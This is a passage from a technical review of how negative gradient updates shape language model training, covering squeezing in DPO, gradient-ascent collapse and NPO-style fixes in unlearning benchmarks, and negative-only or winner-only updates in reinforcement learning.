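*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that if the preferred and rejected responses both become less likely, unseen responses must become more likely, since the probabilities of all whole responses sum to one. The paper also reports measuring this shift. But the sum doesn't determine which unseen responses become more likely. Strings of top-ranked tokens will usually count as unseen, because they rarely match either response in the pair word for word.

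The probability involved is also tiny. A response with a log-probability of −130 has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶, so nearly all the probability was on other responses before DPO began. The simulation by Yan and colleagues starts with 96% of the probability on responses in the preference data, so it exaggerates how much a real model has available to redistribute. Because it includes only two unseen responses, it also can't show whether the gains in probability are random or concentrated.

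Random dispersion should flatten the model's next-token predictions, whereas squeezing should sharpen them, so the rise in the greedy log-probability favours squeezing. A model can assign more probability to its top token at each step and still drift away from its training data, because a sequence of high-probability tokens need not resemble anything a person wrote.

### Which updates lead to the final model

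None of these results shows how much the negative updates affect the final model. The softmax calculation gives the effect of one negative update, but DPO makes hundreds or thousands, mixed with positive updates that also change the model. Wang and colleagues developed endpoint probing to study the whole run.

They first train a model to the end and record its answers to a set of prompts, usually by taking its most likely token each time. They then return to saved copies from earlier in the run. At each one they compute two gradients: that of L_end, the negative log-likelihood of the final answers, and that of the training loss L. The score is their inner product:

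δ = ∇L_end · ∇L

To first order, a gradient descent step on L with learning rate η lowers L_end by ηδ, so the step makes the final answers more likely if the score δ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Because gradients add, the score for DPO is the sum of a score for its positive updates and a score for its negative ones.

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B with DPO on UltraFeedback. They collected final answers to held-out prompts from the same dataset and to out-of-distribution prompts from another. They also studied negative preference optimization (NPO), the bounded unlearning loss, and PPO and GRPO.

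| Training method | Effect of positive updates on the final answers | Effect of negative updates |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | None in the loss | Towards them, but less and less |
| DPO, prompts from the training dataset | Mainly responsible for moving towards them | No steering towards them |
| DPO, out-of-distribution prompts | Towards them early, away from them late | Away from them early, towards them late |
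| PPO and GRPO | Towards them | Away from them |

Negative updates lead the model to its final answers when they are the only updates, as in the NPO runs, but not reliably when positive updates are also present. In DPO, negative updates steer the model only on unfamiliar prompts and only later in training. On Qwen3-1.7B, the two kinds of update swapped roles between steps 120 and 150. The scores for PPO and GRPO mostly cancelled, so the total was small even though the separate gradients were large. Wang and colleagues suggest that negative updates in these methods keep the model exploring other answers, but they note that the scores can't show whether it finds better ones.

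One-step analysis is seriously limited because the direction of one update is not enough to predict the outcome of a training run. Every later update also shapes the model's final answers.

The results don't rule out squeezing as part of the explanation. Early in training, negative updates may strengthen tokens that the current model prefers but the final model will not, which would give those updates a negative score. Late in training, the current model is close to the final one, so anything that strengthens its top-ranked tokens should also favour the final answers. Wang and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3-1.7B with randomly sampled final answers and got the same reversal, but their sampling settings still favoured likely tokens. But squeezing would also predict a late reversal on prompts from the training dataset, and they found none.

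The reversal also does not seem to depend on off-policy data, since it appeared when Wang and colleagues ran DPO on pairs that Qwen3-1.7B had just generated. However, they computed the scores on a fixed sample of pairs from the completed run, so many of the pairs were not freshly generated by the checkpoint they were probing. Endpoint probing also uses plain gradients, while the training used the AdamW optimiser, whose steps can point in a different direction.

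### Removing and rescheduling the negative updates

An update with a negative score can still be useful. Wang and colleagues trained with only the positive half of DPO during the early phase, when the negative half opposes the final answers. In a separate test, they continued from a later copy of the model with only the negative half, when the positive half opposes the final answers. Both changes lowered win rates on AlpacaEval, where GPT-5.5 compared each model's answers to a set of instructions with those of its supervised starting point. The researchers conclude that whichever half isn't driving training restrains the one that is.

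They then built a schedule around the change of roles. Controlled DPO uses the loss

L = 2(1 − λ)L⁺ + 2λL⁻

where L⁺ and L⁻ are the positive and negative halves of DPO and λ rises steadily from zero to one during training. Ordinary DPO corresponds to λ = ½ throughout. For Qwen3-1.7B, the selected schedule uses only positive updates until step 100 and only negative ones from step 200. The negative updates keep DPO's fading weight, so this last phase isn't plain gradient ascent.

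On Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary DPO won 72.1% of comparisons, while several alternative schedules for controlled DPO won between 83.6% and 87.9%. On Llama3-8B, ordinary DPO won 67.1%, and the controlled schedules won between 69.5% and 77.5%. Wang and colleagues repeated the runs with three random seeds and chose their main settings without using the test scores. However, they did not correct the win rates for answer length, and automatic judges often favour longer answers.

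It is less clear why the schedule works. It removes the negative updates early and the positive updates late, and each change lowered win rates when Wang and colleagues tested it separately. Controlled DPO also doubles the strength of the remaining updates, which they did not do in the separate tests, so part of the gain may come from the larger updates. A run with the same doubling but the opposite order would help show whether the order matters.

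Their controlled versions of PPO and GRPO change only the strength of the negative updates, and these also scored higher than the standard methods. The schedule selected for PPO on Llama3-8B periodically weakens the negative updates by up to 99%, while the one selected for GRPO on a function-calling task never weakens them by more than 0.1%. A change that small is unlikely to have improved the model by itself, so chance may explain that gain.

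## Collapse under gradient ascent in unlearning

DPO, PPO and GRPO pair negative updates with positive ones, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the negative updates. Unlearning is the clearest case because the trainer often has only the text to remove, called the forget set, and no replacement text. The simplest method is gradient ascent on the forget set.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent tends to cause what they call catastrophic collapse. For a few steps, the model becomes more like one that never saw the text it is meant to unlearn. Then its general ability drops to zero and it writes gibberish.

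### Why the gradient does not fade

Gradient ascent pushes hardest on tokens that are already very unlikely, so the parameters keep moving after the model has forgotten the text. If training changes only the matrix W, this works as follows:

1. The gradient of log p_s with respect to row s of W is (1 − p_s)h.
2. Once p_s is close to zero, that gradient is almost exactly h, and it stays that long however small p_s becomes.
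3. Each further step therefore subtracts about ηh from the row, and the logit falls by the same amount every time.
4. After t steps the row has moved t times as far, although the model stopped producing the token long ago.

Zhang and colleagues give this argument for a linear classifier and blame the constant step for the collapse.

The movement damages outputs in other contexts. Suppose "hat" is already very unlikely after "She poured the tea into a", and each step lowers its logit by 0.1. After 1,000 steps, the logit of "hat" has fallen by 100 and the logit of "cup" has risen by nearly as much. In the earlier coat context, where the ratio r was 0.3, the logit of "cup" rises by nearly 30. If the probability of "cup" there starts at one in a million, it is still below one in 10,000 after 100 steps. After 1,000 steps, "cup" has nearly all the probability, and the model writes "She put on her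 coat and her cup".

### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), is DPO with the preferred response left out. For an answer y in the forget set, the loss is

L_NPO = (2/β) log( 1 + ( p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x) )^β )

where p_ref is the model before unlearning. The loss can't go below zero, which it approaches as p goes to zero. Its gradient is the gradient of log p multiplied by the weight

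W = 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β)

The weight starts at one, because the model and the reference are identical at first, and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely.

| p / p_ref | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight as β → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.00002 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.18 | 1 |

The last column is gradient ascent. With R = log(p / p_ref), log(1 + exp(βR)) is approximately log 2 + βR/2 when β is small, so the loss is approximately (2/β) log 2 + log p − log p_ref. Only log p depends on the weights being trained.

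These ratios apply to whole answers, so β = 1 weakens the update much sooner than it might seem. A 50-token answer falls to a tenth of its starting probability when each token's probability drops by just 4.5%, so the update would mostly stop while the model could still recite the answer. Trainers use smaller values. For example, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tried 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 in *OpenUnlearning*. At β = 0.1, the weight falls to 0.18 when each of the 50 tokens has dropped to about 63% of its starting probability.

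For a single token in a single context, NPO's weight changes only how fast the model moves along its path, as with the unlikelihood loss. With many answers to forget, the weight also changes the path, because answers the model has already forgotten contribute less to the update while the others contribute at nearly full strength. NPO's updates still pointed towards the model's final answers across the checkpoints Wang and colleagues probed.

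### Linear and logarithmic divergence

Zhang and colleagues prove how fast the two losses move a model in a simple setting. The model is a logistic classifier with two classes and weights θ, and the trainer runs gradient descent with a fixed step size η on n examples to forget. The theorem assumes that

- the inputs are linearly independent, so there are at least as many dimensions as examples;
- the lengths of the inputs and of the starting weights stay within fixed bounds;
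- any two inputs are nearly at right angles, with an inner product of at most a constant divided by n;
- η is at most one (for the NPO result only).

Let D be the square root of the summed squared changes in the examples' logits. Under gradient ascent, D grows linearly with the number of steps t, staying between two constant multiples of ηt/√n. Under NPO, D grows logarithmically, staying between two expressions of the form C√n · log(C′ηt/n + 1), where C and C′ don't depend on t.

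The proof is easiest to follow for one example. Let b be the distance its logit has moved. Under gradient ascent, b grows at a roughly constant rate c. Under NPO, the weight shrinks roughly as exp(−βb), so b grows at the rate c · exp(−βb). Solving this gives

b = (1/β) log(1 + βct)

As β goes to zero, the logit change under NPO approaches ct, the change under gradient ascent. With c = 1 and t = 1,000, gradient ascent moves the logit by 1,000, while NPO moves it by 6.9 at β = 1 and by 46 at β = 0.1. At t = 10,000, the NPO changes are 9.2 and 69, and they keep growing as t increases.

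The theorem explains the speed of divergence better than it explains collapse. With only two classes, probability taken from one can only go to the other, so the theorem can't show how it would be redistributed among several alternatives. D measures movement only on the examples to forget, so it doesn't capture damage elsewhere. The assumption that examples are nearly orthogonal also removes most of the interaction between them, whereas Razin and colleagues found that nearly all the inner products between hidden embeddings in Llama-3-8B were positive.

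### Forgetting invented authors

The main test used TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a set of GPT-4-written question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, with 20 pairs for each. Because the authors are invented, a model can know about them only from fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all 200, then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (1%, 5% or 10%) in ten passes over the pairs about those authors, called the forget set. They judged the results against a retrained model, which was fine-tuned only on the authors to keep.

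One of the benchmark's two main scores is forget quality, which is based on the truth ratio. This ratio is the average probability of five wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded correct answer, after adjusting for length. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with the retrained model's. A value above 0.05 counts as success because it means the test found no significant difference between the two models. This is easier to achieve with 40 questions, as in the 1% task, than with several hundred.

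Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores, so it falls to zero if any score does. The scores are answer probability, word overlap with the reference answer, and truth ratio, each measured on three sets of questions, about the authors the model should remember, real authors, and general facts.

In the 1% task, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth step and then fell sharply. In the 5% and 10% tasks, the score also rose and fell, but it never reached 0.05. A model that has unlearned too much fails this test, as does one that has forgotten nothing, because the retrained model still assigns higher probability to some answers about the unknown authors than to others. Utility quickly dropped to zero. Stopping at the peak would help, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when the peak occurs.

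The KL divergence between the original and unlearned models on the forget set, which measures how far apart their output distributions are, grew very rapidly under gradient ascent. Adding a retain loss, which is ordinary training on text the model should keep, did not prevent this. Under NPO, the divergence grew much more slowly and levelled off. Some earlier unlearning methods had deliberately maximised it, which now looks like a mistake.

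NPO's forget quality reached a plateau. In the 5% task only the NPO variants scored above 0.05, and in the 10% task only NPO with a retain loss did so while keeping most of its utility. Raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved both scores, even though the retain loss does nothing to remove the text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it preserves the general form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model answers as a retrained one would. Raising the weight from 2 to 5 increased utility further but lowered forget quality. With weights of 5 and 12, the method passed the test even when forgetting 50% and 90% of the authors, with utility above 0.55.

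### Delay or prevention

A slower loss delays collapse but does not prevent it by itself. The theorem implies this, since NPO also diverges, and later experiments support it. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) ran NPO on the 5% task for ten epochs, and utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11. They then applied NPO only to the words that carried the private facts. Utility still fell by 74%, and the model became worse at predicting the other words in the same answers, even though the loss no longer targeted them.

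Part of the reason is that NPO starts as gradient ascent. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the weight NPO uses to slow unlearning is close to one for nearly every answer during the first epoch, so it has little effect then, and much of the loss of utility comes early. The reference model also makes the slowing uneven, because NPO slows down once an answer is much less likely than it used to be, even if the model can still reproduce it well. In the paper's test, forget quality was 0.58 on the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 on the longer half.

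Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the reference model and divides the log-probability by the answer's length |y|. If g is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, the weight is

(1/|y|) · 2g^β / (1 + g^β)

This depends on how likely the answer is now, not on how far its probability has fallen. With β = 3.5, one of the values Dorna and colleagues tried, the factor after 1/|y| is close to one for a memorised answer and about 0.16 when g has dropped to 0.5.

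Fan and colleagues compared the methods on the 5% task with Llama-2-7B-chat. Gradient ascent with a retain loss is usually called "gradient difference", and their versions of NPO and SimNPO also include a retain loss.

| Method | Forget quality | Utility | Word overlap on real authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Gradient ascent | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.56 | 0.59 |
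| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

The retain loss accounts for most of the recovery in overall utility, raising gradient ascent's score from zero to within 0.01 of NPO's. The bounded loss improves forget quality. It also improves answers about real authors, which the retain loss doesn't train on directly.

A retain loss can't prevent gradient ascent from destroying knowledge the model should keep on harder unlearning tasks. One task in MUSE, another benchmark, is to forget the Harry Potter books while keeping related knowledge. The original model scored 67 on the knowledge to keep. Gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with a retain loss, reduced this score to 0.1, while NPO reduced it to 24 and SimNPO to 48.

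Combining a fading loss with a retain loss works better than using either alone, for the same reason that unlikelihood can balance ordinary training. As the forget set loses its influence, the retain loss increasingly determines how the model changes. Under gradient ascent, both losses stay at full strength, and the model remains stable only where the retain data happen to cover what the ascent damages. Even the combination protects the model only partly, since nearly two thirds of the MUSE score was lost under NPO.

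### Forgetting too much

Dorna and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU using a newer and smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, and gave each method 27 tuning runs. They scored forgetting, utility and privacy. To score privacy, they ran membership inference attacks, which use a model's probabilities to guess whether it was trained on a given text, and measured how closely the results matched those for the retrained model.

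| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Combined | Combined without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Gradient difference ranks last of the eight unlearning methods when the score includes privacy, but first when privacy is left out. It made the forgotten answers far less likely than they would be under a model that had never seen them, and this abnormally low probability is evidence that the model was once trained on them. The score without privacy is higher when these answers are less likely, and the retrained model, which is supposed to be the ideal, scores only 0.47 on it.

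NPO's forgetting score is also well above the retrained model's, so it probably overshot too. A bounded loss is still lowest at a probability of zero, and it doesn't indicate when the model has forgotten enough. The tuning may have made this worse, since Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings based only on forgetting and utility.

With gradient difference, the model kept 79% of its utility in these runs, so gradient ascent does not necessarily destroy a model's general ability when the ascent is carefully tuned and combined with a retain loss.

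### Answers that come back as paraphrases

An unlearning method can avoid collapse and still leave much of the targeted knowledge in the model. In the MUSE task on news articles, Fan and colleagues found that NPO cut the score for reproducing the articles word for word from 58 to 2.5, but the score for answering questions about their content fell only from 63 to 57. A model retrained without the articles scored 33 on the same questions.

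Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, call this spurious unlearning and attribute it to the squeezing effect. They asked a model that had undergone NPO which language an invented author writes in. The probability of the original answer, a long sentence, had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, so unlearning had succeeded by that measure. But the model still answered that the author writes in English, using a new, shorter sentence.

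To see whether this was typical, the researchers had the original model produce many answers to each TOFU question and sorted them into three bands by probability. A second language model judged how close each answer was in meaning to the one the model was supposed to forget, and those in the most probable band were closest. Answers from the NPO model were almost as close as that band, and much closer than those from a retrained model. During training, both gradient ascent and NPO at first made the most probable band even more probable. Its probability later collapsed under gradient ascent but stayed high under NPO.

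This seems to conflict with results from DPO, where Ren and Sutherland found that rewordings of the rejected response became less likely along with it. The starting probabilities may explain the difference. A memorised answer consists mostly of peak tokens, so suppressing it at first makes the alternatives more likely, whereas the rejected responses in a preference dataset contain many valley tokens. If so, gradient ascent first raises the probability of paraphrases, then lowers it once the target tokens have become valleys. Li and colleagues tracked averages over whole answers, which fit this explanation but can't separate the effects of the softmax from those of shared weights.

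*ReLearn* (2025) describes a similar sequence for individual tokens and calls it a "probability seesaw effect". In a Llama 2 model that already had several likely candidates for the next token, NPO moved the second-ranked candidate to the top, which can still reveal the sensitive answer. Gradient ascent went further and spread the probability over random tokens. In a Gemma model with a single dominant candidate, suppression led straight to a flatter distribution over random tokens. This agrees with the softmax calculation, in which competitors with tiny probabilities gain at nearly the same rate, so none pulls ahead quickly.

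### Suppressing the model's own alternatives

Li and colleagues' remedy is to suppress the likely alternatives along with the target, in one of two ways. The token version, BS-T, replaces the single target token with a mixture. A share 1 − λ of the penalty falls on the target, and a share λ falls on the model's k most likely tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. If those k tokens have a combined probability P, the logit of each one other than the target changes by

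Δz_j = η p_j (1 − λ/P)

Under gradient ascent the change would be ηp_j. The mixture therefore reduces the squeezing term, and reverses it only if λ is larger than P. It also weakens the push on the target. When the k tokens have nearly all the probability, P is close to one and the whole step is almost exactly a gradient ascent step multiplied by 1 − λ, so this basic form of BS-T mostly slows training down. Li and colleagues also allow a temperature setting that flattens the mixture, which would put more of the penalty on the less likely alternatives.

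The sequence version, BS-S, addresses paraphrases more directly. For each question, it samples several high-confidence answers from the model and adds them to the forget set. The model already gives these answers high probability, so suppressing them mostly lowers the peaks of its output distribution.

During training, both versions steadily lowered the probability of the target and of the most likely band. The table compares them with the earlier methods, all with a retain loss. The TOFU columns combine forgetting and utility for Llama 3.1 8B. The other columns show how the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr scored on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores 0.25, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

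| Method | TOFU, forget 5% | TOFU, forget 10% | WMDP biology (lower is better) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Gradient difference | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| NPO | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| BS-T | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| BS-S | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

The gains over NPO are clear on the 5% task and on MMLU but negligible on the 10% task. On MMLU, NPO reduced general knowledge about as much as gradient difference did, so its slower divergence gave almost no protection. RMU, which alters the model's internal representations instead of lowering the probability of the text, preserved the most general knowledge. It scored 0.55 on MMLU and 0.29 on biology.

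The TOFU columns leave out privacy, so they could reward excessive forgetting, as Dorna and colleagues' second ranking does. The two still disagree on the 10% task with Llama 3.2 1B. Li and colleagues score gradient difference below NPO, at 0.52 against 0.58, whereas Dorna and colleagues' scores without privacy put it well above. The two groups scaled utility differently and may have used different training settings. Because choices like these can reverse the order of unlearning methods, small differences between the methods are hard to trust.

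## Negative updates in reinforcement learning

Gradient ascent on a fixed set of texts keeps lowering a token's probability long after the model has stopped producing it. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training text, so a token that has become rare seldom appears in the data to be pushed down again. Sampling therefore has some of the effect of a penalty that fades as the token becomes rarer. This is the main reason negative updates can help in reinforcement learning, but the protection weakens as the model moves away from the version that generated the samples.

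### The average over fresh samples

Suppose a model is choosing the next step of a solution. It picks option i with probability p_i, and w_i is the chance that the answer turns out wrong after that choice. The trainer applies gradient ascent to every wrong answer and ignores the correct ones. Averaged over everything the model might sample, one step changes the logits by

Δz_i = η p_i (W − w_i)

where W = Σ_k p_k w_k is the overall failure rate. An option's logit falls if it fails more often than average and rises if it fails less often. With η = 1 and an overall failure rate of 0.7:

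| Option | Probability | Failure rate | Average logit change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.12 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.09 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.03 |

B and C gain although the trainer never rewarded a correct answer. Rewarding only the correct answers would give the same average step. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so lowering the total for the wrong ones is the same as raising the total for the correct ones. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) states the general rule that, in on-policy training, subtracting a constant from every reward can reduce the noise in the gradient but doesn't change its average.

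The two methods differ in noise because a batch contains only a few answers to each problem. If the model solves a problem with probability q, positive-only training updates on a fraction q of its answers and negative-only training on the remaining 1 − q. When the individual gradients are about equal in length, the noise variance of negative-only training is roughly (1 − q)/q times that of positive-only training. This ratio is about 32 for a problem the model solves 3% of the time and one ninth for a problem it solves 90% of the time. Negative-only training should therefore work best on problems the model already solves fairly often.

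### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues tested negative-only training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B with the 7,500 training problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. For each problem they sampled eight answers, penalised the wrong ones and discarded the correct ones. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 shows whether the model can still find a solution among many varied attempts.

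The table gives pass@1 and pass@256, in per cent, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 / 96.3 | 8.5 / 43.3 | 62.0 / 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100.0 |

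Negative-only training came within about a point of GRPO on pass@1 and matched or beat every other method on pass@256. Its lead over GRPO on AIME is only one problem out of 30. The 5.7-point loss in pass@256 on MATH after positive-only training is much stronger evidence because MATH has far more problems.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with its long-reasoning mode switched off. Negative-only training raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, compared with 93.9% for GRPO and 94.5% for the original model with that mode switched on. Positive-only training did not improve the model and lowered its scores on MATH and AMC.

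Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to how a penalty redistributes probability. Penalizing a wrong step raises each alternative's logit in proportion to its current probability, so most of the probability moves to steps that were already likely under the model. They contrast this with an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability widely and so makes likely tokens less probable even when they are right, and implausible ones more probable. On held-out problems, entropy stayed close to its starting level under negative-only training and fell quickly under positive-only training.

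Zhu and colleagues credit one term with preserving alternatives, but the same term causes squeezing when the wrong step wasn't the model's first choice. Positive-only and negative-only training also have the same average gradient on fresh samples, so the difference in diversity must also have another source. A likely one, which Zhu and colleagues point out, is that negative-only training stops updating on a problem once the model solves it reliably, while positive-only training keeps reinforcing the same answers.

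The paper's main text gives the size of the gradient on the penalised token's logit as p_s(1 − p_s). But the loss used for training, given in the appendix, divides by the token's probability at sampling, as PPO and GRPO do. For a fresh sample, this cancels the factor p_s and leaves a weight of 1 − p_s.

Zhu and colleagues also report a noticeable decline in performance after hundreds of steps of negative-only training. Their remedy, Weighted-REINFORCE, restores the positive updates at a tenth of their usual strength. It did not show this decline, and it scored 76.6% at pass@1 and 96.7% at pass@256 on MATH.

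### When the alternatives disappear

Peng and colleagues repeated these comparisons while tracking the probabilities of the model's top-ranked tokens at each position. Under GRPO, the model increasingly sampled its top-ranked token, and positive-only training strengthened this trend. Negative-only training slowed the trend but did not stop it.

They connect this concentration to pass@k through the expected number of different tokens that K samples produce in the same context:

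Σ_v [1 − (1 − p_v)^K]

If two possible tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, eight samples contain 1.57 different tokens on average. At 0.99 and 0.01, the average falls to 1.08, so nearly all eight samples continue the same way and extra samples add little variety.

The paper proposes candidate-aware support preservation (CaSP), a method meant to keep several options available. In correct answers, it shares a small part of the reward among the model's top few tokens. In wrong answers, it penalises a token more heavily if it was the model's first choice. Both changes apply only at positions where the model is uncertain. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 averaged over six mathematics tests, and pass@1 and pass@128 for two logic tests, SynLogic and BBH. The model for the logic tests was trained on SynLogic problems.

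| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | Llama-3.2-3B, maths | Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | Qwen2.5-7B, BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 / 76.4 | 14.2 / 68.9 | 3.1 / 28.7 | 42.4 / 94.2 |
| GRPO | 41.7 / 76.1 | 23.3 / 69.5 | 34.0 / 48.6 | 54.4 / 86.8 |
| Correct answers only | 39.5 / 72.5 | 20.6 / 67.8 | 27.3 / 43.6 | 54.9 / 82.8 |
| Wrong answers only | 39.5 / 80.3 | 22.5 / 69.7 | not reported | not reported |
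| Weighted-REINFORCE | 41.5 / 80.2 | 22.4 / 68.1 | 0.8 / 3.9 | 15.4 / 38.8 |
| CaSP | 43.4 / 80.5 | 24.0 / 70.8 | 34.6 / 55.1 | 58.4 / 92.1 |

On Qwen, the mathematics results support Zhu and colleagues, because negative-only training loses some accuracy but preserves pass@256. On Llama, its pass@256 is only 0.2 points higher than GRPO's.

On the logic tasks, Weighted-REINFORCE ruined the model. Peng and colleagues conclude that negative samples alone are not enough for hard tasks, although Weighted-REINFORCE also uses positive ones. The model initially solved about 3% of SynLogic problems, so nearly every answer it sampled was wrong, and the method penalises each wrong answer at full strength. The noise argument suggests that these penalties caused the failure. GRPO, by contrast, makes no update on a problem when every answer in the group fails, because all the advantages are then zero.

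### Training on peaks or valleys

YSS and colleagues trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on mathematics problems from NuminaMath-LEAN and let only one kind of token contribute to the loss in each run. They sorted tokens by the sign of the answer's advantage and by whether the token was a peak or a valley under the C(p) rule.

| Tokens in the loss | Entropy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded peaks | Fell | Stable, but soon stopped improving |
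| Rewarded valleys | Rose | Collapsed into random text |
| Penalised peaks | Rose | Collapsed into random text |
| Penalised valleys | Fell | Improved early, then collapsed into overconfident text |

On Qwen3-4B, entropy moved in the same directions, and both runs that raised it collapsed immediately. The run that penalised only valleys did not collapse right away. YSS and colleagues suggest that this model's lower entropy could explain the difference.

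These results are mostly compatible with the advice to penalise likely tokens rather than unlikely ones, though they seem to contradict it, because each run left out one kind of update. For example, a comma might have a probability of 0.9 in a context where the choice of token doesn't affect whether the answer is right. Nine times in ten the model samples the comma, and a penalty lowers its logit by 0.1. Once in ten it samples something else, and a penalty raises the comma's logit by 0.9. The two effects cancel on average. If a run penalises only likely tokens, nothing offsets the decreases, and every ordinary word that appears in a wrong answer becomes less probable. Penalising only unlikely tokens makes the model more and more certain. Each experiment therefore shows the direction of one kind of update but exaggerates the harm it does in full training.

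CaSP shows that penalizing first choices more heavily can work when the other updates remain. CaSP also depends on being restricted to uncertain positions, since applying it at every position lowered pass@1 by 9.3 percentage points.

Despite the cancellation on average, SmolLM3-3B learned quickly but later collapsed when trained on all penalised tokens, in line with the decline that Zhu and colleagues saw. Training on peaks of both signs collapsed rapidly, while training on valleys of both signs was more stable but reached lower rewards. Training on all rewarded tokens matched the baseline, DAPO, a variant of GRPO with separate limits on how far a token's probability may rise and fall.

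Stricter limits on the fall in a token's probability did not reliably help. YSS and colleagues found that the limits mostly remove updates on unlikely tokens, whose probability ratios vary most. This removes penalties on unlikely tokens, which lower entropy, and leaves penalties on likely tokens, which raise it. In their runs on OTT-QA, a set of questions that require searching through tables and text, SmolLM3-3B still collapsed under the stricter limit.

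### Updating only on winners

Winner Advantage Policy Optimization (WAPO), which YSS and colleagues built on these findings, drops every answer with a negative or zero advantage. It keeps the rest of GRPO, including the group average and the cap on how far a rewarded token's probability may rise. GSPO, another GRPO variant, applies its limits to whole answers. The table shows the percentage of exact answers at each run's best checkpoint.

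| Task and model | DAPO | GRPO | GSPO | WAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTT-QA, Qwen3-4B | collapsed early | 20.7 | 27.6 | 37.4 |
| OTT-QA, SmolLM3-3B | 32.6 | 31.3 | 11.8 | 29.6 |
| OTT-QA, Gemma3-4B | 4.7 | 6.6 | 10.5 | 13.7 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 16.6 (collapsed) | 30.7 | 41.3 | 45.8 |
| HotpotQA, SmolLM3-3B | 42.0 (collapsed) | 42.4 | 38.7 | 43.6 |
| HotpotQA, Gemma3-4B | 19.7 (collapsed) | 21.1 | 24.4 | 34.9 |

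WAPO never collapsed in these experiments, and it won five of the six comparisons on multi-step questions. On mathematics, it performed about as well as the other methods within the training distribution. When YSS and colleagues tested the mathematics models on AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B scored 38.4% after WAPO and 45.1% after GRPO, so discarding the negative updates can reduce accuracy. The comparison with GRPO is also weakened because GRPO's best setting allowed a ratio range of nine on either side of one, which puts no limit on how far a penalised token's probability can fall.

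Although WAPO also trains without negative updates, it outperformed Zhu and colleagues' positive-only method in a direct comparison on SmolLM3-3B, where their method stopped improving early. With rewards of one and zero, WAPO's average update is (1 − q) times the gradient of the success rate q, so the updates shrink as the model masters a problem. This self-limiting property is also what makes negative-only training attractive.

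### Correct answers that fail to gain

Fresh samples reduce squeezing, but penalizing an incorrect answer can still make similar correct answers less likely. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren et al., 2025) describes "lazy likelihood displacement" in GRPO, in which the probability of a correct answer barely rises, or even falls, although training rewards it.

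In one experiment, researchers sampled eight answers to each problem and kept the problems with both correct and wrong answers. For each problem, they started from the original model, made a single GRPO update and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answers changed. In a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it fell for a substantial share of the problems. Without the negative updates, it rose much more overall, and several times as much on many problems. In another model, however, it rose less on some problems without the negative updates than with them.

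The smallest gains came on problems whose wrong answers were nearly right. One such answer contained mostly correct steps, and another reached the right result but in the wrong format. GRPO therefore also penalizes words such as "prime" and "intersection" that the correct solution needs.

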